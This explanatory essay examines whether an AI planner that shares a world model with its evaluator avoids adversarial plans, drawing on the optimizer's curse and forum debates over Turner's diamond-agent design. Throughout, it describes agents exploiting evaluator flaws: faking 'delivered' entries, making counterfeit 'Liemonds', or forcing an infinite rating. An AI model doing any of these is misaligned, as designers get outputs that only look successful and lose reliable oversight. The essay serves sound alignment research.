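# Whether a planner that shares its evaluator's world model avoids adversarial plans

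## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting their results. Many planning systems predict with a world model, a learned model of what follows from actions, and every learned model makes mistakes. A system that compares many plans and keeps the one with the best predicted result can therefore choose a plan that looks good only because the prediction is wrong. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, disagree about how often this happens when the same learned model proposes and evaluates the plans. Some argue that it should be rare because the model proposes the kinds of plans it has learned about, and it evaluates those well. Others reply that a capable planner will find the mistakes anyway.

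Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across town before noon. One plan is "catch the 10:40 bus, then walk." The planner proposes such plans, and can use sampling, search or a trained network to do so. The world model predicts that the bus will arrive at 11:15 and the parcel will reach the door at 11:30. A value function, a learned function that scores predicted states or outcomes, gives that result 8 out of 10. The world model and value function together make up the evaluator. The robot compares a few plans this way and carries out the one with the highest score.

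Now suppose the robot's training data never included a certain rail yard, and the world model treats the yard as open ground. A plan that cuts across the yard gets a predicted arrival of 10:50 and a score of 9.5, but a fence blocks the way. This plan is adversarial, meaning that the evaluator rates it highly because of the evaluator's own error. The yard is a blind spot, a region of plans or states where the scores are badly wrong.

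The word "adversarial" can mislead, since nobody is attacking the robot. The opening post of the forum thread *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* asks where an attacker inside an AI system would come from. One commenter answers that the planner acts as the attacker, because it searches for whatever the value function scores highest, and a flawed value function gives very high scores to some things a human would call bad.

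### The optimizer's curse

Even when an evaluator has no blind spots, the option it scores highest tends to be one whose score is too high. This is called the optimizer's curse. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces the term to a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler.

Suppose ten plans each have a true value of 0. The evaluator scores each one with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, so any single score is right on average. But the planner keeps the highest score, which averages about 1.54. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures and shows where they come from. If F(v) is the chance that one score falls below v, the chance that all n scores do is F(v) to the nth power. For a standard normal score, F(1) is about 0.841, and 0.841 to the tenth power is about 0.18.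 So the winning plan scores above 1 about 82% of the time, even though its true value is 0. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two plans, 0.85 with three and 1.16 with five.

The general proof doesn't assume that the plans have equal true values or that the noise is normal. Let the winner be the plan with the highest score, and the best plan the one with the highest true value. The winner's score is at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is no higher. The evaluator therefore overestimates the winner by at least as much as it overestimates the best plan. If the evaluator is unbiased, its error on the best plan averages zero, so its overestimate of the winner averages at least zero.

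The curse shrinks when the plans differ in true value. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) considers three plans whose true values lie an equal step apart. With a step of one standard deviation of the noise, the overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the best plan gets the highest score 73% of the time. With a step of two, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The curse also shrinks when the plans share errors, because only errors that differ between plans can change which one is chosen. If the robot's world model makes every bus five minutes too fast, all the bus plans gain equally and their ranking relative to each other stays the same.

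A plan's score can also be inflated without the planner making a bad decision. With ten equal plans, the planner expects too much but loses nothing by its choice. It can choose badly when the evaluator is much more wrong about some plans than about others. A commenter on the forum essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows this with ten boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, and the commenter shifted each of their labels by a large random error. The highest label was 60. Anyone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

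A blind spot is an extreme case of a bad label. With normally distributed noise, the curse grows slowly with the number of options because huge errors almost never occur. The same essay puts the overestimate for thirty options at about two standard deviations, not much more than for ten. But if a few plans have enormous errors, one of them wins as soon as it is among the candidates. How often the planner proposes a plan from a blind spot then matters much more than the evaluator's typical noise.

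Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the decision-maker combines each score with a prior estimate and a measure of the score's reliability. This pulls down high scores from noisy sources. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those probabilities. His objection is especially strong for blind spots, because a blind spot is a region where the agent doesn't know how unreliable its scores are.

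### The argument in three premises

A second commenter in the forum thread gives the argument for shared models almost complete in a few sentences. The agent does not run through all possible plans. It samples from a learned generator of histories, a history being a course of events that includes the agent's own actions. Past histories that went well have tuned this generator. The agent scores some of the samples and picks a good one. Most samples will resemble what worked before, and on plans of that kind the agent's scores are mostly reliable. A good generator also lets the agent get by with fewer samples. Set out as premises:

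1. Coverage: the planner's proposals are on-distribution, meaning that they resemble the data from which the evaluator learned.
2. Accuracy: on plans of that sort, the evaluator's scores are close to right.
3. Weak selection: the planner compares too few candidates to reach the rare errors that remain.

The conclusion is that the plan the agent carries out will rarely be adversarial.

A planner's proposal distribution is the probability it gives to proposing each plan, before any scoring. Let δ be the share of that probability on plans unlike the training data, and ε the share on plans that resemble the data but that the evaluator badly overrates. If the planner draws n candidates and every unfamiliar plan is counted as adversarial, the chance that at least one candidate is adversarial is at most n(δ + ε). The premise of coverage keeps δ small, accuracy keeps ε small, and weak selection keeps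 n small. The number n is one measure of selection pressure, which is how strongly the system filters plans by score. If n is in the billions, even very familiar proposals and a very good evaluator offer little protection.

Coverage is hard to define because the evaluator's world model and value function may have learned from different data. The robot's world model might have been trained on years of street video, and its value function on a few hundred rated deliveries. A plan could then resemble the world model's training data but differ greatly from the value function's. Sharing the world model helps with gaps in its coverage but not with gaps in the value function's.

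Coverage is also harder to maintain when a task demands more originality. The commenter who cast the planner as the attacker points to Nikola Tesla, who had no experience of three-phase motors before he invented one, but knew enough physics to reason about it. An agent that only proposes familiar plans would miss such inventions. New plans are often new arrangements of familiar steps, but the evaluator then has to be accurate about the arrangements too.

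### What "sharing a world model" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three arrangements, and the premises fare differently in each.

In outside search, an ordinary search algorithm queries the world model. The forum thread gives a standard example, an agent that runs Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible action sequences and mostly explores the branches that score well. An action network suggests moves, the world model predicts their results, and a value network rates them. The planner and evaluator rely on the same world model, but the search procedure is not part of that model and favors whatever scores well. If the world model treats the rail yard as open ground, the search will find the route across it just as it would find a real shortcut. Any coverage comes from the action network, to the extent that it suggests familiar moves.

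A trained proposer is a network that has learned from the evaluator's scores to make proposals, or that takes the world model's internal state as input. The usual form is actor-critic training, in which the actor proposes actions, a value function called the critic scores them, and each training step adjusts the actor to raise the critic's score. A commenter in the thread gives the example of a critic that overvalues blue diamonds. Training then pushes the actor harder towards actions that obtain blue diamonds, and a clever enough actor that later finds blue paint may paint other diamonds blue. The defender of the three premises replies that the actor only gets such a push in situations that training reached, so it learns nothing about errors it never encountered in training.

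Both commenters may be right, because training passes the critic's errors on to the actor in familiar situations but doesn't determine whether the actor shares them elsewhere. A further difficulty for weak selection is that a trained actor may propose only one plan when it runs (n = 1), even though many training steps have already pushed it towards whatever the evaluator overrates. Counting the candidates at decision time therefore leaves out most of the selection pressure.

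In self-sampling, the agent picks among whole histories sampled from the model, each containing both actions and their consequences. The argument is strongest here because the same data shape both the plans the model generates and the consequences it predicts. The training data contained no trips across the rail yard, so the model is unlikely to generate a route through it, and its predictions about the yard are poor.

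This holds only if the score has not already tilted the sampling. The critic in the thread describes an agent that draws each history h with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Z

where U(h) is the utility the agent assigns to the history, T is a small number that works like a temperature, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This agent also takes its plans from its world model. But at T = 1, an error that adds 10 to the utility of a history makes that history about 22,000 times as likely, and at lower temperatures the effect is far stronger. The defender grants that U would have to withstand adversarial inputs in such a design, and disputes only that anyone should or could build a planner that way.

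The defender's own generator also has this problem to some degree, since it is tuned to favor histories that went well. If the agent tried the plans and success was judged by the real results, the tuning weeds out plans that rest on false predictions, but if success was judged by the evaluator's predictions, the tuning makes such plans more common.

### Two kinds of error

So far "error" has covered two different things. A world-model error is a wrong prediction about reality. A value error is a difference between the value function and what the designers wanted, which can exist even if the prediction is perfect.

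The route through the rail yard results from a world-model error. The robot sets off, meets the fence and delivers late, and its own value function gives the actual outcome a low score. An agent built to deliver parcels has good reason to avoid such errors. It can favor routes it has data on, check the map, or distrust a score that looks too good. The defender of the three premises relies on this point and compares the agent with human planners. People who want a good plan don't pay someone to write the most convincing-looking one, because they know how easily it would mislead them.

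As an example of a value error, suppose the designers wanted recipients to have their parcels, but the value function learned to score the word "delivered" in the tracking system. The robot could enter the word and leave the parcel at the depot. The world model would predict the outcome correctly, and the resulting score would be as high as expected. A commenter in the thread makes the same point with money. If training gives an agent a value function that rates counterfeit bills as highly as real ones, printing a million counterfeits fully satisfies the agent's values, even though people wanted real dollars.

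The two errors are detected in different ways. Smith and Winkler, following a 1984 paper by Harrison and March, use the term "postdecision surprise" for the gap between the value a decision-maker expected and the value that resulted. A world-model error produces a surprise that the agent can register and learn from, but a value error produces none, so someone has to check the outcome against what the designers intended. In an experiment, comparing predicted with actual reward can therefore reveal the rail yard error but will never reveal the false tracking entry.

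The argument for sharing a world model is mostly about world-model errors, though it may apply indirectly to value errors. If nearly all the deliveries in the training data were honest, a self-sampling robot will mostly propose honest deliveries. But if a false entry comes up among the candidates, nothing would lead the evaluator to score it lower.

### Grader optimization

The argument grew out of a dispute among alignment researchers in 2022 and 2023, mostly on internet forums. Alex Turner, one of those researchers, criticized designs in which one part of an AI proposes plans, another part grades them, and the proposing part's main or only goal is a high grade. He called this grader optimization. A robot that aims for a high score is a grader-optimizer, and it succeeds if its plan fools the evaluator. A robot that aims to deliver parcels, and scores a few routes to find the quickest, is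 not a grader-optimizer. Turner argued that an agent like the delivery robot has no motive to look for plans that fool its evaluator, and he sketched a design for such an agent that samples changes to its plan from its own world model. Critics replied that an agent that keeps whatever scores highest will select for the evaluator's errors whether or not it has a motive to. The three premises bear directly on that reply because they concern how often a planner proposes a badly overrated plan, whatever the agent's goal.

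## Alex Turner's design for an agent that plans with its own world model

Turner published the design in 2022 as about a page of pseudocode at the end of an essay on how an AI could have goals. He warned that the pseudocode left a lot out. The design was his answer to a question he had put to his readers, which was how to build a smart agent that makes lots of diamonds if nobody can build an evaluator that correctly judges how many diamonds every possible plan would produce. Diamonds are a common example in AI alignment because it is fairly easy to say what counts as one.

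Turner's answer depends on treating a value as a bundle of learned influences on decisions, which he calls a shard. For a person who likes candy, one influence might make them grab candy when they see it, another might make getting candy a subgoal when they are hungry and low on sugar, and a third might make them salivate at the word "candy." Without the salivating, the person would still like candy. Turner calls such influences "nonrobust" because some of them can be weak or missing without much effect on how much candy the person gets. By contrast, if an agent searches all possible plans for the one an evaluator scores highest, a single badly overrated plan is enough to make the agent choose wrongly.

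### The planning loop

Turner's agent has a world model and a single shard, the diamond shard, which scores predicted outcomes by their diamonds. In the terms used so far, the two together are the evaluator. The agent plans like this:

1. It starts with an empty plan, which is to do nothing. The world model predicts the consequences and the diamond shard scores them.
2. The world model samples five possible changes to the current plan.
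3. The agent applies one of the changes. The same world model predicts what the changed plan would lead to, and the diamond shard scores that prediction.
4. If the score beats the current plan's, the agent adopts the changed plan and goes back to step 2. Otherwise it tries the next of the five.
5. If none of the five raises the score, the agent carries out the plan it has.

The printed code differs from these steps in two places, and both look like slips. First, after building the changed plan, it queries the world model with the old one. Run that way, every change would tie with the current plan, so the agent would never adopt one. Second, after accepting a change, the code moves on to the next of the same five samples, although Turner wrote in a comment on that line that it should generate more. The steps above follow his comments.

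The design lies between self-sampling and outside search. The world model generates the proposals, so there is some reason to expect them to be on-distribution. But an ordinary loop outside the world model keeps whichever proposals score higher.

### How much selection the loop applies

An agent that looks at five options at a time may not satisfy the premise of weak selection, because it builds each new batch on the last change it accepted, so the selection compounds. Selection can be measured in bits. Picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so picking one of five takes about 2.3. Twenty rounds could reach 46 bits, which is as much as picking one plan out of about 95 trillion, even though the agent would have scored at most a hundred changes.

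The 46 bits are an upper bound, because the agent takes the first improvement it finds instead of the best of the five. If half of all sampled changes raise the score, one round makes any particular improvement only about twice as likely to enter the plan as a single unfiltered sample would. Twenty such rounds give about 19 bits, or one plan in 550,000.

Either way, the number of candidates understates how strongly the planner selects for high scores. The bound n(δ + ε) assumes that the planner draws all n candidates from the same proposal distribution. Here, later candidates depend on which earlier ones scored well, so using n = 100 in the formula would make the planner seem safer than it is.

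How much harm this does depends on how the evaluator's errors combine. Suppose that every change is really worthless, so that any rise in the score is an error, and that the evaluator scores the empty plan correctly at 0. Consider two cases:

- Each complete plan gets its own independent error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The agent soon holds a plan that is hard to beat. On average it accepts about two changes and ends up with an overestimate of about 1.5, close to the figure for picking the best of ten plans.
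- Each change brings its own error of that size, and the errors add up. Half of all changes now look like improvements, however far the agent has already gone. It accepts 31 changes on average before a batch of five fails. Each adds about 0.8, so the final overestimate is about 25.

The delivery robot would be in the second case if its world model slightly overestimated how good every shortcut was. Each added shortcut would look sensible, but the finished route would be very bad.

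Improving the plan in small steps protects the agent from some blind spots, because each version has to score higher than the last. If the steps towards a blind spot lower the score, the agent won't get there unless the world model happens to generate the whole change at once.

The training data can also cover the agent's plan less well as the agent revises it. The world model samples changes to the current plan, and after thirty changes, that plan may resemble nothing in the training data. Both the proposals and the predictions would then be about a kind of plan the model wasn't trained on.

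Finally, the loop may produce a plan to run another search. Turner's notes on the code mention a plan to use a different search method, for example to look for ways to improve the agent's diamond synthesis. The limit of five samples doesn't apply inside that search, so the loop alone can't guarantee weak selection. Turner's case for the design therefore depends more on which plans the agent would think of.

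### Ordinary planning and reflection

Turner grants that no agent can escape the optimizer's curse entirely, but he argues that it comes in degrees. For example, if he is choosing among three research directions and is grumpy while considering the second, he may pass over the best one. He doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal, because the plans he ordinarily considers involve fairly small errors. An extreme adversarial plan would be something like thinking in detail about a superintelligence so persuasive that it talks you into building it. People don't come up with that when they plan their month, and Turner sees no reason why an agent that wants diamonds would.

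This is the premise of coverage, and the experience of human planners supports it. That experience is decent evidence about agents that plan roughly as people do, but weaker evidence about an agent built to find diamond-making methods nobody has thought of.

Turner's other argument is that a reflective agent's world model includes the agent and its own thinking, so it can predict what will happen if it spends the next hour on a given line of thought. Suppose it could either work on its diamond synthesis methods or search for plans in a way that simulates hostile superintelligences. It predicts that the simulated minds would trick it into expecting diamonds that never appear. It works on synthesis because it chooses the option that it expects to produce more diamonds.

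Turner distinguishes the score of a plan from the score of evaluating that plan. In his illustration, the adversarial plan would get the largest number the computer can store if the agent evaluated it. But evaluating the plan has a score of −1, so the agent never evaluates it.

Turner illustrates the role of motive with a mother who wants her son to work hard. She could make him care about doing what she would evaluate as hard work (Turner calls this son "evaluation-child") or about working hard itself ("value-child"). Evaluation-child benefits from any plan that fools his model of his mother. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator able to withstand an equally intelligent planner motivated to fool it, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator were somewhat smarter. Value-child gains nothing by fooling himself. In Turner's story, he meets his friends before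 school, hears them talking about the video game Fortnite, and predicts that he will daydream about it in math class, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and starts walking away.

Value-child succeeds because his world model is right about what distracts him. The delivery robot's world model treats the rail yard as open ground, so if the robot uses that model to check whether it is wrong about the route across the yard, it will find no problem. Reflection works best against traps that the agent can recognize from a rough description, such as "a simulated mind that wants to trick me," and helps much less with a gap the agent doesn't know it has.

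Vivek Hebbar, another participant in the discussion, described a form of reflection that doesn't require knowing where the gaps are. The agent asks its evaluator to score the plan "search very widely and do whatever I rate highest." A sensible evaluator can work out that it must overrate some plans and that a wide search would find them and turn out badly, so it gives the search a low score. Hebbar pictured the evaluator as an approximation to some ideal utility function. Turner denied that people have such a function, but said that his own account also allows for agents that think about improving their evaluations.

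Hebbar's reasoning could help the robot, which might refuse to compare a million routes even if it knew nothing about rail yards. It would still have to decide how many routes are too many. Another commenter described this trade-off from personal experience, saying that considering more plans makes one more likely to find an unusually good idea, but also more likely to do something really bad.

The pseudocode includes very little of this, and Turner said he didn't yet have satisfying pseudocode for a reflective planner. In the loop, the agent predicts and scores each change as it comes up, with no earlier step where it could decide not to consider one. Reflection can still affect the score of a plan such as "run a wide search," because the world model can predict where the search would lead. But if working out a plan's consequences were dangerous, as with the persuasive superintelligence,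 the agent would already have worked them out before scoring the plan.

### Errors that the agent did not seek

A commenter, tailcalled, objected that value-child can still go badly wrong. In tailcalled's example, value-child asks a friend to perform brain surgery on him, mistakenly believing it will help. Turner granted that value-child could make such an error, but replied that value-child hadn't been looking for it, whereas evaluation-child puts all his intelligence into finding plans that his evaluator misjudges.

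That difference affects how often errors come up. An agent that searches for errors gets better at finding them as it gets smarter, while an agent that doesn't should meet them only as often as its planner happens to propose them. In terms of the three premises, having no motive to search for errors keeps δ and ε small. But the surgery example also supports the critics' reply that selection needs no motive, because a child who sincerely wants to work hard has every reason to go ahead once the idea comes up and the world model predicts a good result.

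Turner himself also raised the problem that an agent with several shards can contain an adversary. Suppose a person has one shard for luxury goods and another for helping people. The luxury shard favors buying a golden laptop, and the plan reaches the rest of the mind with an emphasis on how the purchase will stimulate the economy. This makes the plan look good to the altruistic shard, though it isn't especially altruistic. Turner notes that this is known as motivated reasoning in people.

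Here the planner and the evaluator are parts of one agent and share all its knowledge, but one part still gains when another misjudges. Turner expected this problem to fade once an agent was smart enough for its shards to reach an agreement with each other. The pseudocode doesn't test this because its agent has only one shard.

In the comments, alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that one shard is safe either. He imagined an agent that values diamonds and runs huge fleets of diamond factories. It finds a process that saves energy but leaves some impurities. At that scale even a saving of 0.001% is worth a lot, so the agent thinks hard about whether the product still counts as diamond. Shah said one could describe the agent's search for efficiency as an implicit search for errors in its own concept of a diamond, a concept the agent then has to defend.

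One of Turner's defenders replied that the agent's wish for diamonds also governs how it thinks about the concept of a diamond. The agent could look for savings that raise no such doubt, or accept 99.9% purity only after finding a way to commit itself never to lower the standard again. Shah agreed that such an agent would try to avoid the error. He added that an agent aiming for high evaluations could be just as careful about its evaluator if it too could reflect on its own thinking.

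### Where the plans come from

The pseudocode surprised Shah because it looked to him like a standard agent that picks plans by their predicted consequences, which he had expected Turner to call a grader-optimizer. The sampling step and the loop seemed to serve only to find plans that the diamond shard scores highly. Turner answered that improving a plan locally is very different from searching all plans for the highest score, but he admitted that he couldn't yet define grader optimization precisely.

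Shah also argued that considering only two or three plans doesn't by itself make an agent safer, because those plans aren't picked at random. Some process has already selected them from an enormous range of possibilities, and if it favored plans that the evaluator overrates, all of them may be bad. The same applies to the five samples in Turner's loop.

Shah imagined changing the design's features one at a time to see which mattered. He first replaced sampling with a search for the input that maximizes the evaluator's output, either by trial and error or by following the evaluator's gradient, the direction in which its score rises fastest. He agreed with Turner that the new agent would be more likely to find adversarial plans. But the agent's goal and evaluator had not changed, so Shah thought the danger had grown because the planner now considered different plans, not because the agent had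 become a grader-optimizer.

Shah's other change affected only the evaluator, which now rated a plan by predicting the rating it would itself give in the future. The original agent would reject a plan to study the evaluator and trigger an arithmetic error that makes its output infinite, because it predicts that the plan would produce no extra diamonds. The altered agent predicts an infinite rating, so it may well carry out the plan. Shah blamed this on a badly built evaluator, and said that a good one would give a low rating to any plan to search for its errors.

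Turner and Shah agreed that sampling plans from a learned model turns up fewer adversarial plans than searching directly for high scores, which is the point that matters most for the three premises. Shah listed as a general precaution that the planner should stay close to the kinds of plans its evaluator has experience with. They disagreed about whether this has anything to do with what the agent values.

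Turner thought that one can't swap out the evaluator in a design like his and assume that the planner stays the same, because an agent's values and its planner develop together. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans differently, but they also think of different plans, since each has spent years learning about the things they care about. Similarly, an agent rewarded in training for making an evaluator output high numbers will have learned about that evaluator and will readily think of studying its code, while an agent rewarded for diamonds will mostly think of plans involving diamonds.

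This argument supports coverage better than the pseudocode does, because it explains why the proposals would be harmless. Shah accepted most of it but thought it moved the problem to training. If an agent is safe because of what training rewarded, someone has to show that training rewarded the right things. He asked why the mother would not get an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work, and so signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

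### What the evaluator knows about the plan

Sharing a world model also gives the evaluator information about what a plan would do. Suppose a planner proposes to synthesize a DNA sequence and release it into a pond. An evaluator that sees only the finished plan may not be able to tell what the sequence does, so a planner could easily get a harmful plan past it. In Turner's design, the evaluator uses the same world model that the planner used to come up with the plan, so it could probably tell what the DNA was for.

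Shah agreed that this is an advantage over an evaluator that sees only finished plans. He identified the difficulty as the informed oversight problem, which is how to ensure that whoever judges an AI's output knows enough about how the AI produced it. For example, a reader who sees only an essay may be unable to tell that an AI system plagiarized it, even though the system may have that information.

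But Shah argued that a separate evaluator could have this information too, if its designers let it see the reasoning behind the plan or even the planner's whole training history. He also thought that Turner would face the same problem earlier, during training. Suppose the agent puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and its trainers reward it because they believe the diamonds are real. They are then teaching it to value pictures of diamonds, and shared information can't correct that error.

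Sharing a world model therefore has a limited benefit. It keeps the planner from having relevant information that the evaluator lacks, and it would expose a plan whose harmful purpose is already in the model. But it can't supply a fact that the model lacks. If the model were wrong about what the DNA does in a pond, the planner and the evaluator would make the same mistake, and neither would detect it.

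A gap in knowledge that the planner and the evaluator share may sometimes help. One commenter suggested that the learned heuristics that produce an agent's plans might miss certain ways of getting reward, especially in situations unlike those in training. The agent would then never propose those plans, however highly its evaluator would have scored them. As with self-sampling, this only helps if the planner and the evaluator miss the same things. If the robot's planner has learned that straight lines across open ground save time, it will propose crossing the rail yard even though it has no data about the yard.

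The same commenter suggested describing the design as one that keeps plans close to some starting distribution. Turner didn't find that description natural, and thought that an agent with good values could end up considering very strange and impressive plans. Elsewhere he said that such an agent could search as many sensible plans as any other, using reflection to stay away from the adversarial ones. An agent that searches this widely loses much of the protection that coverage and weak selection provide, and relies mostly on reflection to avoid adversarial plans. A reader asked Turner what mechanism would make it easier to start with a few safe plans and expand the range than to start with all plans and remove the dangerous ones. The pseudocode has no such mechanism, since its agent accepts any change that raises the score.

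## Would a capable planner find counterfeit diamonds?

On February 9, 2023, DragonGod, a master's student in theoretical computer science, asked on the forum LessWrong whether the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust, meaning that they hold even for inputs that someone has chosen in order to break them. Two commenters, DaemonicSigil and Charles Foster, then argued at length about whether an agent with good motives would find its evaluator's errors anyway. DaemonicSigil answered that the planner acts as the attacker. Foster's replies contained the argument that the three premises spell out.

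DragonGod could see why a public chatbot needs this kind of robustness, since some of ChatGPT's users were trying to break it, but an agent's own planner seemed different. DragonGod reasoned that if a system wants to break its own safety properties, its designers have already made a massive mistake somewhere else.

Another commenter answered with a story about a tabletop role-playing game. The game master has planned epic battles, but the players discover that the alchemy rules let them make an enormous explosion from bread, garlic and a first-level healing potion. They use it to kill everything, including the final boss. The players are following the rules and trying to win, and they have nothing against the game master.

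### Diamonds and Liemonds

DaemonicSigil's main example is an agent meant to make diamonds. Its value function gives the same score to "Liemonds," clever fakes that are much cheaper to make. Suppose the agent can afford to make either 1,000 diamonds or 50,000 Liemonds. The value function counts each stone as one, so the Liemond plan scores 50 times as high, although the designers would consider it worthless.

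This is a value error, so the agent will be satisfied with a warehouse full of Liemonds. DaemonicSigil stressed that the plan is adversarial only from the designers' point of view.

Nobody in the example wants fewer diamonds, but "adversarially robust" suggests an opponent who is trying to make things worse, as one commenter in the thread pointed out. The commenter said that designers often need only a weaker property, which is that selecting hard for a high score still gets them plenty of what they wanted. But the same commenter noted that the two requirements may be equivalent if Liemonds and diamonds compete for a limited resource, such as a factory's capacity.

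DaemonicSigil used the example to argue that reflection isn't enough. An agent deciding what to think about next could simulate other superintelligences, research diamonds or research Liemonds. It rejects simulating the superintelligences because they might hack it, as Turner expected, but then chooses Liemonds over diamonds because Liemonds are cheaper.

### Why the agent might never look for fakes

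Foster assumed that the agent had learned a value function that works in ordinary circumstances but has flaws that someone could find. He argued only that these flaws needn't matter much, not that such an agent would be easy to train.

During training, the agent got rewards for obtaining diamonds. This strengthened the parts of its network that detect diamonds and favor plans for getting them. For example, it may have learned that studying geology helps it find diamonds, so it has a reason to think about geology again.

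Making Liemonds (counterfeit diamonds) takes different steps from making real ones. An agent that tries to make real diamonds and fails will produce some kind of junk, but it won't produce Liemonds unless it sets out to make them.

During training, the agent never got a reward for finding a loophole in its concept of a diamond, so it has no learned tendency to look for one. A loophole would get a huge score if the agent considered it, but the agent would have to think of the loophole before that score could affect its choices.

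Foster also denied that a value function is automatically an agent's goal. He pictured the planner as a general tool that takes a goal as input, such as finding a route to a bar or a way to get promoted. The value function influences which goals a person sets and which plans they accept, but the planner is trying to find the route, not to maximize the value function. Foster granted that the planner would look for flaws in the value function if the agent gave it the goal "maximize my value function," but he saw no reason to expect the agent to do that by default.

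Finally, he thought that looking for diamonds would tend to correct the agent's concept. An agent that starts out unable to tell diamonds from Liemonds can look up the word "diamond," read about clear, hard stones, or go to a jewelry store. The information it finds will mostly be about real diamonds. The more real diamonds it finds, the more its training favors the methods that led to them.

Another participant supported the distinction between what shapes a system and what the system pursues with two examples. Training put GPT-3, an early large language model, under strong pressure to predict text accurately, yet when asked to choose its own training data, it doesn't pick the most predictable text. Similarly, the visual part of the brain learns to reduce its prediction errors, but people don't sit in dark rooms all day, even though that would reduce those errors further.

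These examples are good evidence that a training objective need not become a goal, but weaker evidence about Liemonds. To find Liemonds, the diamond agent only needs to care about diamonds as its own value function recognizes them and to compare ways of getting them. It doesn't need to care about its training objective.

### Why it might find them anyway

DaemonicSigil expected a capable agent's planner to become a good general-purpose optimizer that uses a model of the world to find ways of raising the score. If there were an obvious way, the planner would find it, even if the plan were unlike anything the agent did in training, because the agent could work it out by reasoning.

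For example, an agent that can think of starting a restaurant, working as a programmer or opening a print shop can also think of counterfeiting money. The counterfeiting plan may be a small change to the print shop plan. Foster had suggested that the agent would usually settle on an honest plan before thinking of the dishonest one. DaemonicSigil replied that a smart agent compares several plans before choosing.

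DaemonicSigil's other example was a person who places a high value on saving lives and imagines copying people's minds into a pleasant computer simulation where they can go on doing things together. The person decides that the copies would count as alive, so helping people freeze their heads for later uploading would save many lives. Everything that taught this person to value life involved living human bodies. If evolution is the designer, the plan is a bizarre hack, because the uploaded people have no genes.

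The example is a stronger objection to Foster's case than the counterfeit money is, because the person isn't cheating. They never inspect their own values for flaws, and they give their planner a normal goal. So an agent can reach a strange plan without having learned to look for loopholes. But the example depends on the person judging that an upload is alive, and someone else who values life might consider the same idea and reject it. In the Liemonds example, DaemonicSigil assumes that the value function accepts them.

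A new environment can also make possible counterfeits that the agent never learned to avoid. DaemonicSigil imagined two types of Liemond, X and Y. Only type Y is possible during training, so the agent learns to avoid it. Type X becomes possible once the agent is working in the real world, and what the agent learned about type Y doesn't rule out type X.

Foster thought this missed the point. Any agent might do badly in unfamiliar surroundings, but they were arguing about whether the agent would seek out the gaps. He accepted that the agent could push toward them but denied that it would. DaemonicSigil thought the new environment mattered because it revealed the gaps, and that the planner would then push toward them in the course of its ordinary work.

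They also disagreed about what training does to an agent that exploits its value function. DaemonicSigil offered a rough model in which the agent happens on a new flaw in its value function about every 100 training steps. It gets inflated scores for about 50 steps, until people label the results as bad and training corrects the value function. During those 50 steps, training also strengthens whatever part of the agent led it to try something weird. The correction changes only the value function, so nothing weakens that tendency once the flaw is gone.

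Foster replied that this tendency gets no net reinforcement, while the parts that lead to diamonds keep getting more, so its influence shrinks. By DaemonicSigil's numbers, however, the tendency does get some net reinforcement, because it is reinforced half the time and never weakened. Whether it is never weakened depends on the training method. In many actor-critic methods, an action becomes less likely when it turns out worse than the critic expected, so the actor too would become less likely to use a trick that had stopped working.

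DaemonicSigil suggested ensuring that the planner avoids bad plans by penalizing the action network whenever people reject an outcome that the value function rated highly. DaemonicSigil expected this to make the agent less willing to explore, and saw no reason why a learned habit of avoiding bad plans would carry over to new situations any better than the value function does.

DaemonicSigil supposed that there were 1,000 Liemond plans to find, and that training stopped the agent from thinking of all but five. An optimizer would still be searching for those five. Suppose there are a million possible plans and the agent considers 100 of them at random. With 1,000 Liemond plans among them, it has about a 10% chance of finding at least one. With five, the chance is only about 0.05%. The restriction therefore helps a great deal if the search stays that small, but an agent that considers all million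 plans will still find the five. DaemonicSigil assumed a long search, and argued that weakening the optimizer enough to make it safe would also stop it from doing much.

Foster rejected the random haystack, arguing that what an agent finds depends on where it looks. An agent that asks for diamonds at jewelry stores will come across many diamonds and few Liemonds. Foster considered this selectivity part of searching well, not a weakening of the search, because the space of possible plans is so large that any effective planner has to ignore most of it.

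### Three kinds of agent

The two named three agent designs so that they would stop misunderstanding each other. The names are useful because the score affects each agent's choice differently.

The first is ThermodynamicBot, the agent described earlier, which samples histories in proportion to exp(U(h)/T). Foster initially objected that it couldn't work because, to give one history the right probability, it would need to know the utilities of all the others, which it hasn't sampled yet.

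DaemonicSigil answered that with some world models, the agent doesn't need to list every history. In a factor graph, a model made of many small relationships between variables, designers can add the utility as a few extra relationships. If the graph has few or no loops, an algorithm called belief propagation can then work out the probabilities by passing messages between neighboring variables, with the same result as if the agent had considered every history. In other cases, a neural network might approximate the calculation.

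Foster and DaemonicSigil agreed that this agent needs an adversarially robust utility function U. Foster argued against building it, quoting Turner's complaint that an agent which considers every plan has to spend effort protecting its utility function from its own search. DaemonicSigil thought the design might be practical, and expected that improving the neural network version would make it better at finding adversarial plans for the same reason it would get better at finding good ones.

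Giving this agent an initial preference for familiar plans wouldn't help much. Suppose the agent initially considers a Liemond plan a million times less likely than a diamond plan. The diamond plan has a utility of 20, the Liemond plan has 40, and T is 1. The exponential multiplies the odds in favor of Liemonds by about 485 million, so the agent ends up preferring them by about 485 to 1. Foster's alternative was a learned generator whose samples the agent scores only after they are generated. He compared this to generating ten thousand face images and picking the best one.

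PolicyGradientBot is closest to what Foster had in mind. It is one large network that takes in observations, predicts what will come next and chooses an action. Policy gradient training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. The trained agent can act without scoring a list of plans. Its values are whatever parts of the network push it towards one action or another.

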